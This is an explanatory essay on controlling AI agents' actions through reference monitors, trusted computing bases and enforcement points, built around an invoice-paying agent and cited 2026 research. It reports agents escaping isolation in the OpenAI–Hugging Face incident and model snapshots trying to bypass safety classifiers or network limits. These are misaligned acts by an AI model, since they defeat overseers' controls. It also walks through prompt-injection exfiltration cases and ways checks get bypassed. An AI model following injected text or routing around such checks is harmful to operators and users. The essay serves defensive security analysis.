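# What must be trusted to control the actions of AI agents: reference monitors, verifiable logs, and closed and open deployments

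## What does it mean to control an AI agent's actions while it runs?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, turning the model's outputs into actions and feeding the results back as new input. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Controlling an agent while it runs means determining which of the model's outputs take effect, and so which files the agent opens, which messages it sends and which payments it makes. This is separate from training, which shapes what the model tends to output. The subject is older than language models, because operating systems have had to restrain programs of unknown quality since the 1960s, when many people first began to share one machine.

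### From text to effect

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Everything else an agent does depends on the software around the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. "Plans" here means only that the model produces text we would associate with planning if a person had written it. The software that runs this loop is the harness. It gives the model its instructions and the latest results, reads the model's output, and passes any tool call on for execution. A tool call is structured text that names an operation and its arguments, such as "pay", an account number and an amount.

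Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. The furniture maker is the agent's operator, meaning it runs the agent and sets its limits. The agent has tools for reading a mailbox, looking up purchase orders and making payments. A timber merchant emails an invoice for €4,800. The harness puts the text of the email into the model's input, and the model outputs a call to the order lookup. The harness runs the lookup and returns the matching order. The model then outputs a call to the payment tool, with the merchant's account number and €4,800. This call is still only text, so the harness, or something behind it, can discard it before any money moves, but once the bank has accepted the payment, the money is gone.

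*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches or affects protected resources. The boundary is wider than the payment example suggests, and includes file access, commands, network traffic and changes to stored state. One of the paper's case studies shows why stored state belongs there. The attack used two operations that hardly look like actions, saving a note and displaying an image. Instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or document could be saved in the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

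### Three routes to the same wrong payment

Now suppose the agent outputs a call to pay €48,000 to an account that does not belong to the timber merchant. How could this happen?

An outsider may have caused this by hiding an instruction in the invoice, in white letters on a white page, to use a new account and a larger amount. This is prompt injection. It works because the model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which part carries authority. Developers have tried marking the parts and detecting instructions hidden in data, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have got around both defenses. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt hidden in a code file directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a simple network command that the product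 allowed without human approval. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker.

The agent may also make mistakes. Reid and colleagues list several ways language models are unreliable: they fabricate answers, lose track of the task over long contexts, react to small changes of wording and misstate their confidence. Twenty emails into a thread, for example, the model might attach another supplier's account number to the merchant's invoice and misplace a decimal point, without anyone intending it. Even a very capable agent can do this now and then, so a payments department cares less about whether the agent can process an invoice than about whether it does so every time.

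The remaining possibility is that training left the model with an objective the company does not share. For example, if training rewarded closing cases, the model might pay a dubious demand because payment ends the correspondence. More alarmingly, it might divert money to an account that it can draw on later. Either could happen without a malicious email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a case of agents exploiting the systems that should confine them. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced model-level safeguards, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. It is debatable whether those models had goals of their own.

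The operator can put a check between the harness and the bank and give it a policy, meaning explicit rules about which actions and flows of data are permitted. In this example, the agent may pay only accounts in the supplier register, which the accounts department maintains and the agent cannot edit, and it may never pay more than the amount outstanding on an approved purchase order. The check receives an account number, an amount and an order, and it blocks the payment because the account is not in the register. It does not use the cause of the request, so it would block the payment whether the cause was the hidden instruction, the blunder or the misaligned model.

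This is useful because the cause is the hardest thing to establish. Telling whether a model is deceived, confused or misaligned would require interpreting its internal workings or guessing from its behaviour, but the check needs only a lookup and a comparison.

The check also cannot stop a harmful action that its policy allows. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to pay an inflated invoice from a registered supplier, and the sum stays within the purchase order, the payment goes through even though the check worked as designed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people meant.

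The paper argues against replacing the company's check with a model trained never to request a wrong payment. Its argument is partly historical. Researchers tried for years to make image classifiers robust to hostile inputs, but attackers kept evading the defences, and the pattern has repeated with language models. From this record, the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model. That might be false, but the case for a check doesn't depend on it, since a model immune to every hidden instruction could still misplace a decimal point. A better model is still useful because it makes fewer bad requests for the check to refuse.

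### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, partly because separate machines and blanket clearances were expensive. Its advisers thought a secure shared system might cut the cost of handling classified data by 20 to 40 percent. But users could write their own programs, and a program could attack the operating system that kept the users apart.

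The advisers, a panel of specialists under contract to the consultant James P. Anderson, called the threat the "malicious user". Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explains that the term avoids a futile argument about motives, since the defence against a foreign spy is the same as the defence against a disgruntled clerk. The panel did, however, distinguish deliberate attacks from accidents. Systems of the time gave some protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack, because their designers had considered only honest mistakes. A mistake can affect any part of a system, whereas an attacker looks for the part that is unprotected. Likewise, a check on an AI agent doesn't need to determine the cause of each request, but its designer has to assume the most hostile one.

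The panel's answer was the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The invoice agent would have its own row, which would let it read the mailbox and the purchase orders. Its cell for payments would hold the conditions about the register and the amount.

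Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the check can grant itself anything.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs bypass the check, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, or that nothing bypasses it.

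He then applied these requirements to Honeywell's HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

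Anderson argued that hiring people to attack a system and repairing what they find could not replace analysis, because a failed attack would show only that one team had found no way in. The Air Force had seen such "tiger teams" at work, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded.

The panel also left out some things that a reference monitor depends on. The hardware must work, communications must be secure, and the system must know for certain which user each program is acting for. The last condition is harder to meet with the invoice agent, because it acts for the furniture maker but what it does depends on text that strangers have written.

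By 1975 computer scientists had turned experience of this kind into general design principles, three of which bear directly on agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every resource for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. It also calls for caution about reusing earlier approvals. If the accounts department removes a supplier from the register at noon, an approval from that morning must not let a payment through in the afternoon. Least privilege means that each program holds only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs a tool that pays invoices but not one that opens bank accounts. It should not have the second tool, so that no hidden instruction can make the agent misuse it. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part simple and small, because a flaw that lets too much through goes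 unnoticed in ordinary use, and people have to find it by reading the code line by line.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* checks eleven real attacks on agents against these and related principles. It finds that complete mediation failed in three of them and that data flowed somewhere it should not have in all eleven. The researchers chose the cases themselves and judged them in hindsight, so the proportions mean little, but the `ping` attack shows how data can get past a permission check. The product's rules allowed `ping`, even though the command was carrying secret keys. A monitor will miss this if it judges each request without regard to where its contents came from.

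### What "trusted" means

Everything so far assumes that the check itself works. For the furniture maker, this means that the supplier register is correct, that the code comparing account numbers is correct, and that the machine runs that code and not a substitute. Together, such parts form the trusted computing base, or TCB. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. For agents, it is more useful to define the TCB as all the components whose failure or corruption could break the policy.

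In computer security, calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, not that it is reliable. A component is trusted if a forbidden payment could go through when that component behaves as badly as possible. A corrupt register could let such a payment through, so the register is trusted even if the accounts department maintains it carelessly. The model is untrusted, however good it is, because even a corrupt model could only request a forbidden payment, which the check would block as long as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the model as untrusted, without assuming either that it is misaligned or that it is not.

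Without the check, the bank receives whatever the model outputs, so the model becomes part of the TCB. In effect, so does anyone who can email the company, because an email can steer the model.

What belongs to the TCB also depends on the policy. If the furniture maker adds a rule that the agent may pay only for timber that has arrived, the loading bay's records join the TCB, and a warehouse clerk can break the policy by recording a delivery incorrectly. Each addition is another thing that must be correct for the policy to hold, and on a real system the TCB already includes at least the operating system.

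### Preventing and proving

Preventing unauthorized actions and keeping evidence of what happened are separate aims, and a system can achieve one without the other. Suppose the timber merchant complains in March that nobody paid the January invoice. Even if the monitor worked perfectly, the company would still have to show what the agent requested, what the monitor permitted and what the bank received. For that it needs a record, which a monitor does not automatically keep. But a record cannot replace the monitor, because accurately recording a €48,000 payment to a thief does not stop the payment.

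A check can refuse a payment regardless of why the agent requested it. But someone then has to decide whether to filter the mail, rewrite the agent's instructions or stop using the model, and that decision depends heavily on the cause. A record of what the model read before it made the request will often help to identify the cause.

Computer scientists in the 1970s considered whether reliable evidence of a breach might sometimes replace prevention. It can when discovering the breach allows a remedy. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up another. But an intruder in a computer system may be able to erase the evidence, so the record itself needs protection. One form of protection is a tamper-evident log, which is built so that later changes to its entries can be detected.

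Who has to believe the record depends on who governs the agents and the systems they use. Reid and colleagues draw helpful distinctions here. In a closed deployment, which they call singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents and the systems they act on. In a federated deployment, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as the furniture maker and its suppliers might on a shared purchasing platform. In an open environment, agents meet counterparties with whom their operator shares no governing authority, such as the agent of an unknown timber seller.

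## Which parts must be incorruptible?

One way to find the furniture maker's TCB is to consider its components one at a time. Suppose an attacker fully controls one component while everything else works as designed. If the agent can now do something that the policy forbids, the component belongs to the TCB. A component that would only let the attacker delay payments doesn't count, because a delay is not a forbidden action.

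To apply the test, suppose the harness and the agent's tools run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one called the host. The harness calls a model on its provider's servers. The monitor runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, and applies the policy on registered accounts and outstanding amounts. When the monitor approves a payment, a small program submits it to the bank with the company's credentials, the secret keys that identify the company to the bank. A log records each request and verdict.

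*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) splits the monitor's job in two. Confinement means the agent's effects leave its environment only through the monitor, and only after the monitor has released them. Authorisation is the decision about which effects to release. Kairos, the paper's monitor for coding agents, is meant to guarantee confinement even against a fully hostile agent, but the paper claims no such guarantee for authorisation. The two depend on different components, so it helps to run the test separately for each.

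### What confinement needs

The isolation layer is the software that keeps the agent inside its virtual machine. If this layer is corrupt, the agent can bypass the monitor, open its own connection to the internet and send the contents of the mailbox anywhere. A corrupt host is worse, because whoever controls it can replace the monitor or read the bank keys out of memory. Some hardware can check which operating system a machine loads, but then the hardware has to be trusted.

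Designers can easily define the isolation layer too narrowly. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the isolated agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this service could make outbound requests on the agents' behalf, and agents in separate runs used its writable storage to communicate. Considering what would happen if the service were corrupted would have shown that the isolation depended on it.

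The monitor itself is the simplest case, since a corrupt monitor releases everything.

For a resource outside the agent's environment, such as a bank account, the credential store and the program that uses the credentials must be incorruptible, along with the host, the isolation layer and the monitor. The monitor may approve €4,800 for the timber merchant, but a corrupt payment program could then send the bank a different order. If the credential store is corrupt, the agent may learn the bank keys. The agent can't call the bank unnoticed from its virtual machine, but it could hide the keys in an ordinary reply to a supplier, and an accomplice could then make payments from anywhere. The company could lose money this way even though confinement in the sense of Hempel and colleagues still held, because every effect of the agent passed the monitor.

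The furniture maker must also trust the model's provider with what the model reads. Everything the harness puts into the model's input travels to the provider's servers, and Kairos treats that connection as internal to the agent. A provider working with the attacker could pass on every email and purchase order that the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker, and note that operators can drop this assumption by running the model inside the isolated environment. The furniture maker does not have to trust the provider with what the model requests. Even a colluding provider could not make a forbidden payment, because the monitor checks each payment whoever wrote the request.

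This set does not include the policy. If someone corrupts the policy, the monitor will let the €48,000 payment through. But every payment still has to pass the monitor, so the company has one place where it can correct the rule or stop all payments.

### What authorisation needs

Authorisation requires everything that confinement requires, and the policy must also be correct. Here the policy includes the data its rules use, so the supplier register and the purchase orders must be trusted too.

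How the policy can be changed matters as much as its content. Suppose the accounts department updates the register whenever an email announces new bank details, and the agent can email the accounts department. The agent can't edit the register itself, but it can ask a clerk to do so. If the clerk rings the supplier before making the change, that check is part of the TCB. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rule-based monitor called FORGE, excludes policies that authorise actions able to compromise the TCB, such as changes to the policy itself. That exclusion is reasonable for a formal guarantee, but the furniture maker still has to ensure that its own policy authorises no such actions.

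Layering the policy reduces the damage a bad change can do. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a root policy and an operational policy, which must both permit an action. The operational policy may add requirements for evidence, such as a second signature, but it can't remove or weaken the root policy's requirements. Suppose the root policy allows payments only to registered accounts and only up to €20,000, and the operational policy sets a lower limit for new suppliers. Someone who corrupts the operational policy might remove the lower limit, but the root policy would still block a payment of €48,000.

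Under the present policy, the user's task doesn't have to be trusted, because the monitor never reads it. An attacker who replaced the bookkeeper's instruction to process today's invoices with an instruction to pay a strange account would gain nothing. But if the company adds a rule that the agent may pay only the invoices the bookkeeper has named, a forged instruction could release a payment the bookkeeper never asked for, so the channel that carries the task becomes part of the TCB. Kairos also depends on the task. When its policy can't settle a case, a language model or a person compares the effect with the user's task, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the task.

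The monitor's memory of past actions must be trusted for a similar reason. The rule about the amount outstanding depends on it. Once the merchant's €4,800 has been paid, nothing is outstanding on that order, and the monitor should refuse a second payment. If someone wipes the record of the first payment, the monitor will allow another, even though the policy is unchanged, and the same will happen each time the record is wiped.

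FORGE makes this dependence precise. It keeps a graph of events, in which an edge means that one event may have influenced another, and its rules use Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret. An event inherits the labels of everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction, then reads a sensitive internal file, then tries to email an outsider. The rule blocks the email. But Datalog treats any fact that is neither recorded nor derivable as false. If an attacker deletes the record that the file was sensitive, `HasSecret` no longer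 holds, and a policy that allows whatever it does not deny will let the email through. For rules that require an approval, the danger is that an attacker inserts a false approval, which lets the action through. Deleting a real approval only makes the monitor block the action.

The memory also has to be current. If two requests to pay the same invoice arrive together, both might be checked while €4,800 is still outstanding, and both would be approved. Wu and colleagues address this with a single-use grant for each approved action. In each of 100 trials of a small prototype for financial transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. This works only if nobody tampers with the store of grants. If someone restored yesterday's copy, a grant the agent had used since then would look unused.

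### What evidence needs

Now suppose the attacker controls the log. They can delete the agent's request for €48,000 or invent requests it never made. But the monitor doesn't read the log, so its verdicts stay the same and no forbidden payment goes through. Neither confinement nor authorisation therefore requires a trustworthy log.

This changes if the monitor starts to read the log. If it calculates the amount outstanding from the log, the log serves as its memory, and a false entry can cause it to release money. Engineers may well want to keep a single record, since the log and the monitor's memory contain many of the same entries.

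Evidence requires a recorder that sees each event and writes it down truthfully, and a tamper-evident log. If the recorder signs its entries, the attacker must not have the signing key. The natural place for the recorder is at the monitor, because every effect passes there. Evidence therefore depends on confinement, since a payment that bypassed the monitor would be missing from even a perfectly kept log. It depends less on the policy. Even if someone corrupts the policy and the monitor approves a payment to a thief, an accurate log can still show what the monitor approved and when.

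### What published designs ask operators to trust

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that has more trusted parts than the layout above. A central registry issues signed identities to agents. A security kernel holds the keys and checks what agents do, and agents reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters. On the host, the design uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small checking programs inside the operating system, to restrict each tool to a list of permitted files and network addresses.

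The table compares what AgentKernel and three other designs declare.

| Design | Declared TCB | Further assumptions | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, isolation, policy and monitor; also data labels and the machinery that tracks them, where the policy governs flows | The monitor checks every security-relevant action before it takes effect | Whether the policy captures what people meant |
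| Palumbo and colleagues (FORGE) | Code that intercepts actions, tracking of what influenced what, and monitor | The policy states the user's intent | Policies that authorise actions able to compromise the TCB |
| Hempel and colleagues (Kairos) | Isolation layer, monitor and host | The monitored channels are the only ones; the model provider does not collude with the attacker; the user, task, operator and policy are out of the attacker's reach | Escape from isolation, covert channels, availability, and harm from the agent's reply text alone |
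| Zou and colleagues (AgentKernel) | Registry, security kernel, three adapters, eBPF and cryptography | The registry's signing key is safe; the adapters are the only paths; the host operating system enforces the lists | Physical and side-channel attacks, and compromise of the host's kernel |

Some of the differences are only in how the papers list trusted parts. Palumbo and colleagues do not list the host, but it belongs on the list under the removal test because a corrupt host could rewrite their monitor's memory. Hempel and colleagues leave the policy off their list because they define the TCB for confinement alone, and they separately assume that the attacker can't reach the policy. A short list therefore doesn't show that a design requires little trust, since the design may also depend on assumptions outside the list.

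Zou and colleagues say that their TCB is large and that they have not minimised it. When they discuss its size, they include classifiers built on language models, which they leave out of their formal list. One classifier filters text before it reaches the agent, and another, the validator, judges whether an unclear action fits the user's goal. They ask whether sufficiently expressive fixed rules and eBPF restrictions could make the validator unnecessary.

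The removal test gives a partial answer. A corrupt validator would approve every unclear action that reached it, but the agent's signed identity and each tool's declared permissions would still limit the tools. The validator must therefore be trusted for authorisation but not for confinement. Hempel and colleagues similarly keep the judge in Kairos out of the TCB for confinement, because it reads untrusted text and an attacker may manipulate it. They let it decide only the cases the policy leaves open.

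Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge the identity of any agent. Zou and colleagues suggest spreading trust in the registry across several parties, for example by requiring them to sign together. The furniture maker could probably do without a registry. It has one agent and writes its own policy, so it doesn't need a registry to tell agents apart when applying its rules.

AgentKernel has one feature that reduces how much trust it requires. When one agent delegates work to another, the kernel checks that the child agent's maximum permissions fall within the parent's (*S*<sub>child</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>parent</sub>). A careless policy further down the chain can narrow these permissions but can't widen them. This is still only a claim about the design, because Zou and colleagues have neither proved it mechanically nor tested the whole system under realistic workloads.

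### Could the company trust the model instead?

All four designs leave the agent's own model out of the TCB, for good reasons beyond the removal test. Anderson wanted the trusted part to be small enough to analyse completely, and nobody can analyse a large language model completely. There is also no precise specification to check the model against. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that an operator can tighten explicit rules without undoing earlier protection. If the furniture maker lowers its payment limit, every payment the old limit blocked is still blocked, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. Leaving the model out of the TCB also lets the company switch to another model without redoing its security argument.

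The opposing view is that robust models, with learned defences around them, are now good enough, and that strict external controls require too much engineering and block too much legitimate work. The evidence for this view has improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, but at rates of only 0.5 to 8.5 percent. *SecPO* (2026) trained a small open model on attacks that adapt to the defence, which cut the success rates of three such attacks from 85–95 percent to 7–12 percent.

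The best results come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark of attacks chosen because they worked across many models, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success, down from 5.5 percent for the previous Opus model. Anthropic also tested the model on 129 browser tasks containing injections by professional attackers, with ten attempts at each. With the company's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack succeeded.

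That last result depends partly on a check that is outside the model and can block its actions. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect what the model is about to read, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without any safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 tasks, or 15 when the model's extended thinking was off. The check is learned rather than a set of explicit rules, but it is still an argument against relying on the model alone. Zero out of 129 also does not show that attacks never succeed. Even if the tasks were a random sample of real attacks, a defence that failed against 2 percent of real attacks would get a clean score about one time in fourteen.

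Attackers can also keep trying. In coding tests without safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of its attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking. But it had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and it broke 13 of them at least once. Probes reduced this to 4. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, who optimises against the same scenarios and doesn't risk detection. Still, an attacker could easily send a furniture maker 200 invoices. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the general lesson from results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attack success rose from 4.7 percent at one attempt to 63 percent at a hundred, so a defence like this reduces incidents without guaranteeing a limit on them.

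Attackers are improving as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attackers may be running out of successful attacks, but that a swarm of cooperating agents could still get even the most robust models tested to make tool calls unrelated to the task. These calls were chosen at random, however, and the Gemini models ran without their external safeguards.

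Robustness doesn't carry over reliably between settings or models either. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts in the coding tests and 29.7 percent in the browser tests, though the attackers differed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs and GPT-5-Nano, from the same family, in 8.4 percent. A company that gave its agent a browser, or moved to a more capable model, would have to test the agent again.

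Resistance to injection also doesn't help when a model misbehaves without any injected instructions. Anthropic monitored internal use and found that in under 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Opus 5 or an earlier snapshot tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to complete a task. In one case, a snapshot tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick similar to one another model had used in training. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the weakness the trick relied on.

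Sandboxes also fail, as the Hugging Face incident showed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes that failure to incomplete implementation, not to the approach. This defence is somewhat weak, because a supporter of robust models could say the same about any successful injection. I think the better argument for sandboxes is that engineers can find the route through the package service, close it, and check that it is closed. When retraining a model lowers the success rate of attacks, they still don't know which attacks remain.

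For some harms, however, the company has little protection besides the model. No rule blocks an inflated invoice that stays within its purchase order, so the furniture maker relies on the model to detect it. The model is therefore outside the TCB only for what the policy forbids.

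## Where must the monitor stand so that no action goes around it?

The furniture maker's monitor can block a payment only if the request reaches it. Suppose a hidden instruction has led the model to request a €48,000 payment to an account outside the supplier register. On its way to the bank, the request passes five places where the company could put a check: the model's prompt, the harness, the operating system, the edge of the virtual machine and the bank's interface.

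### Checks close to the model

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "Pay only accounts in the supplier register." This check has more context than any other, because the model reads the email, the purchase order and the bookkeeper's task together. But the sentence can't intercept a call, so if the model outputs a forbidden one anyway, the harness passes it on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules of this kind meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The model may not follow the rule, injected text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to it. A company that relies on the rule has to trust the model and, in effect, everyone whose text the model reads.

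A hook is a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. It receives the account number, the amount and the order as separate fields, so it can look up the account in the register and block the call. But it checks only the calls it covers. If the agent also has a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, it can write a script that contacts the bank without triggering the hook on the payment tool. A hook on the shell would run, but it would have to work out from the script's text what the script will do.

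Li and colleagues found this weakness in three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In all three, access checks sit in individual tools and not around the whole process, so the agent can use the shell to complete a file write that the file tool has refused. The paper argues that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority by default, and that agents have few internal protections against it. Of 116 mechanisms described in operating-systems textbooks, only 11 carried over to agents intact and 65 had no counterpart. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent can bypass by another path.

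Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and argument. The researchers tested 25 of them on the three products. Of those, 16 held, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 changed from missing to degraded. The verdicts cover protection inside the agent, not a sandbox around it.

Li and colleagues rate hooks as tamper-proof, but Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that an agent can undo any check that runs in its own process. Even if the checking library has no bugs, the agent's code can leave out the call to it, replace the library's function with one that approves everything, or change "refused" to "allowed" before anything acts on the verdict.

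The answer depends on the agent's tools. The invoice agent can read mail, look up orders and request payments, none of which lets it alter the harness. If it had a shell that ran with the harness's permissions, it could edit the hook's files. The company therefore has to trust the harness and make sure that no tool lets the agent change it.

A check must also be in force before the first action it is meant to control. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command into a shared code project. Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran the command. It now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings.

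### Checks beneath the agent

A program can open a file, start another program or send data over the network only through the kernel. A check in the kernel can therefore cover the payment tool, the shell and any script the agent writes, if it applies to all their processes. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses kernel features in macOS and Linux to confine shell commands. A sandboxed command can read files, but it can write only inside the working folder and has no network access by default. A process outside the sandbox determines whether these limits apply to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a hidden instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without them.

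The kernel, however, can detect only that a process is trying to open an encrypted connection to the bank. It can't distinguish a €4,800 payment from a €48,000 one, or the timber merchant's account from a thief's. If it allows the connection, the forbidden payment goes out with the legitimate ones. The company has to trust the kernel and any more-privileged service that acts on the agent's requests.

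A monitor at the edge of a virtual machine runs on the host, outside the agent's environment. The virtual machine has its own kernel, and if an agent takes over that kernel, its traffic must still pass the host's check. Kairos puts its monitor here, and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, puts some of its protections here. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen on the computer.

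A check at this edge covers everything that leaves, but it may not detect what the traffic is being used for. Cowork originally had a list of approved internet addresses, which included Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside party disclosed an attack that used this approval. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy, the program that relays traffic to the internet, let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards approving an address as granting the agent every function it can reach there.

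The company has to trust the host, the software that runs the virtual machine, and the proxy. At Anthropic, the established isolation software held up, but the proxy its own engineers had written failed. Some tools may also have to run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers onto the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. If the furniture maker's payment tool ran on the host, a check at the virtual machine's edge would not cover the tool's own connection to the bank.

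### The bank's own check

The bank sees the account, the amount and the credential on every payment order, whichever route the order took. If the bank let the company attach a list of payees and a ceiling of €20,000 to a credential, it would refuse the €48,000 order even if the agent had escaped from its virtual machine and bypassed the company's monitor.

But the bank doesn't have the purchase orders, so it can't tell whether the company still owes the timber merchant €4,800. It also sees only payments, so it can't stop an email that gives away the customer list. The company has to trust the bank's software and everyone who can change the limits.

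These limits must cover the payment as well as the connection. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, the permissions of a gym's agent specified which interface it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A bank credential that allowed "payments" without naming payees would have the same defect.

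### Knowing what an action means and missing none

The company's rule is about suppliers and invoices, but the layers that miss the fewest actions work with files and connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. Conventional software handles it with intermediate layers. The kernel controls which files a web browser may write, and the browser, which distinguishes between websites, controls which site receives which cookie. An agent turns a request in ordinary language into a shell command with no such layer in between.

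The furniture maker can avoid much of this problem by combining two checkpoints. The lower one lets nothing leave the virtual machine except requests to the monitor, a rule it can enforce without understanding payments. The monitor then receives an account, an amount and an order, and applies the rule about suppliers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, as long as they jointly check every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them.

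This restriction makes agents less flexible. It barely affects the invoice agent, which needs only a few kinds of request. A coding agent has to install packages, run tests and consult websites, so a few fixed kinds of request aren't enough. Each general channel that engineers open for it carries traffic that the monitor may be unable to interpret.

### Counting the paths in one system

Son moves the check on tool calls into the kernel, to try to cover every call while still checking what it means. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard by which agents find and call tools. In Son's experimental operating system, Anima OS, agents run as sandboxed programs, and a gateway in the kernel reads the name and arguments of each MCP tool call. The gateway checks the format, the agent's trust level, the rate of calls and known attack phrases. A language model then judges whether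 the call is dangerous, and finally the call is tested against a set of fixed principles. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

The first version of the paper claimed that the system had 123 paths from agents to protected functions and that the gateway mediated 100 percent of them. In the revision of July 2026, Son withdraws this claim and reports a new count of 59 paths, of which the gateway mediates 43:

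| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No verdict needed | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the fourth column only read descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six are a real gap. Their names (`put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`) suggest that they store and retrieve data and exchange messages. Son plans to bring them under the gateway at a later milestone.

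If we exclude the ten harmless paths, the gateway covers 43 of the remaining 49, or 88 percent. That isn't nearly enough for complete mediation, because an attacker needs only one unchecked path. The gap matters for agents that run as ordinary programs, but agents inside Son's sandbox can't make system calls at all. Son therefore claims complete mediation only for direct calls to the sandbox functions and the MCP tools. This claim assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and that the compiler isolates the sandbox correctly.

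The gateway checks the calls on a mediated path, but it can decide wrongly. On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, it let through 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it let through 27 of the 37 dangerous calls. Putting the check in the kernel protects it from tampering, but the gateway still has to interpret what a call means, and this one relies on a language model for that.

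The trusted part is also large. Anima OS has about 286,000 lines of code, about 194,000 of them in the kernel. Since a line of code usually produces several instructions, the kernel is probably larger than the operating system that Anderson judged far too big to analyse. Even a gateway that the agent can't alter or bypass may be impossible to verify if it shares a kernel with so much other code.

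### Who holds the keys

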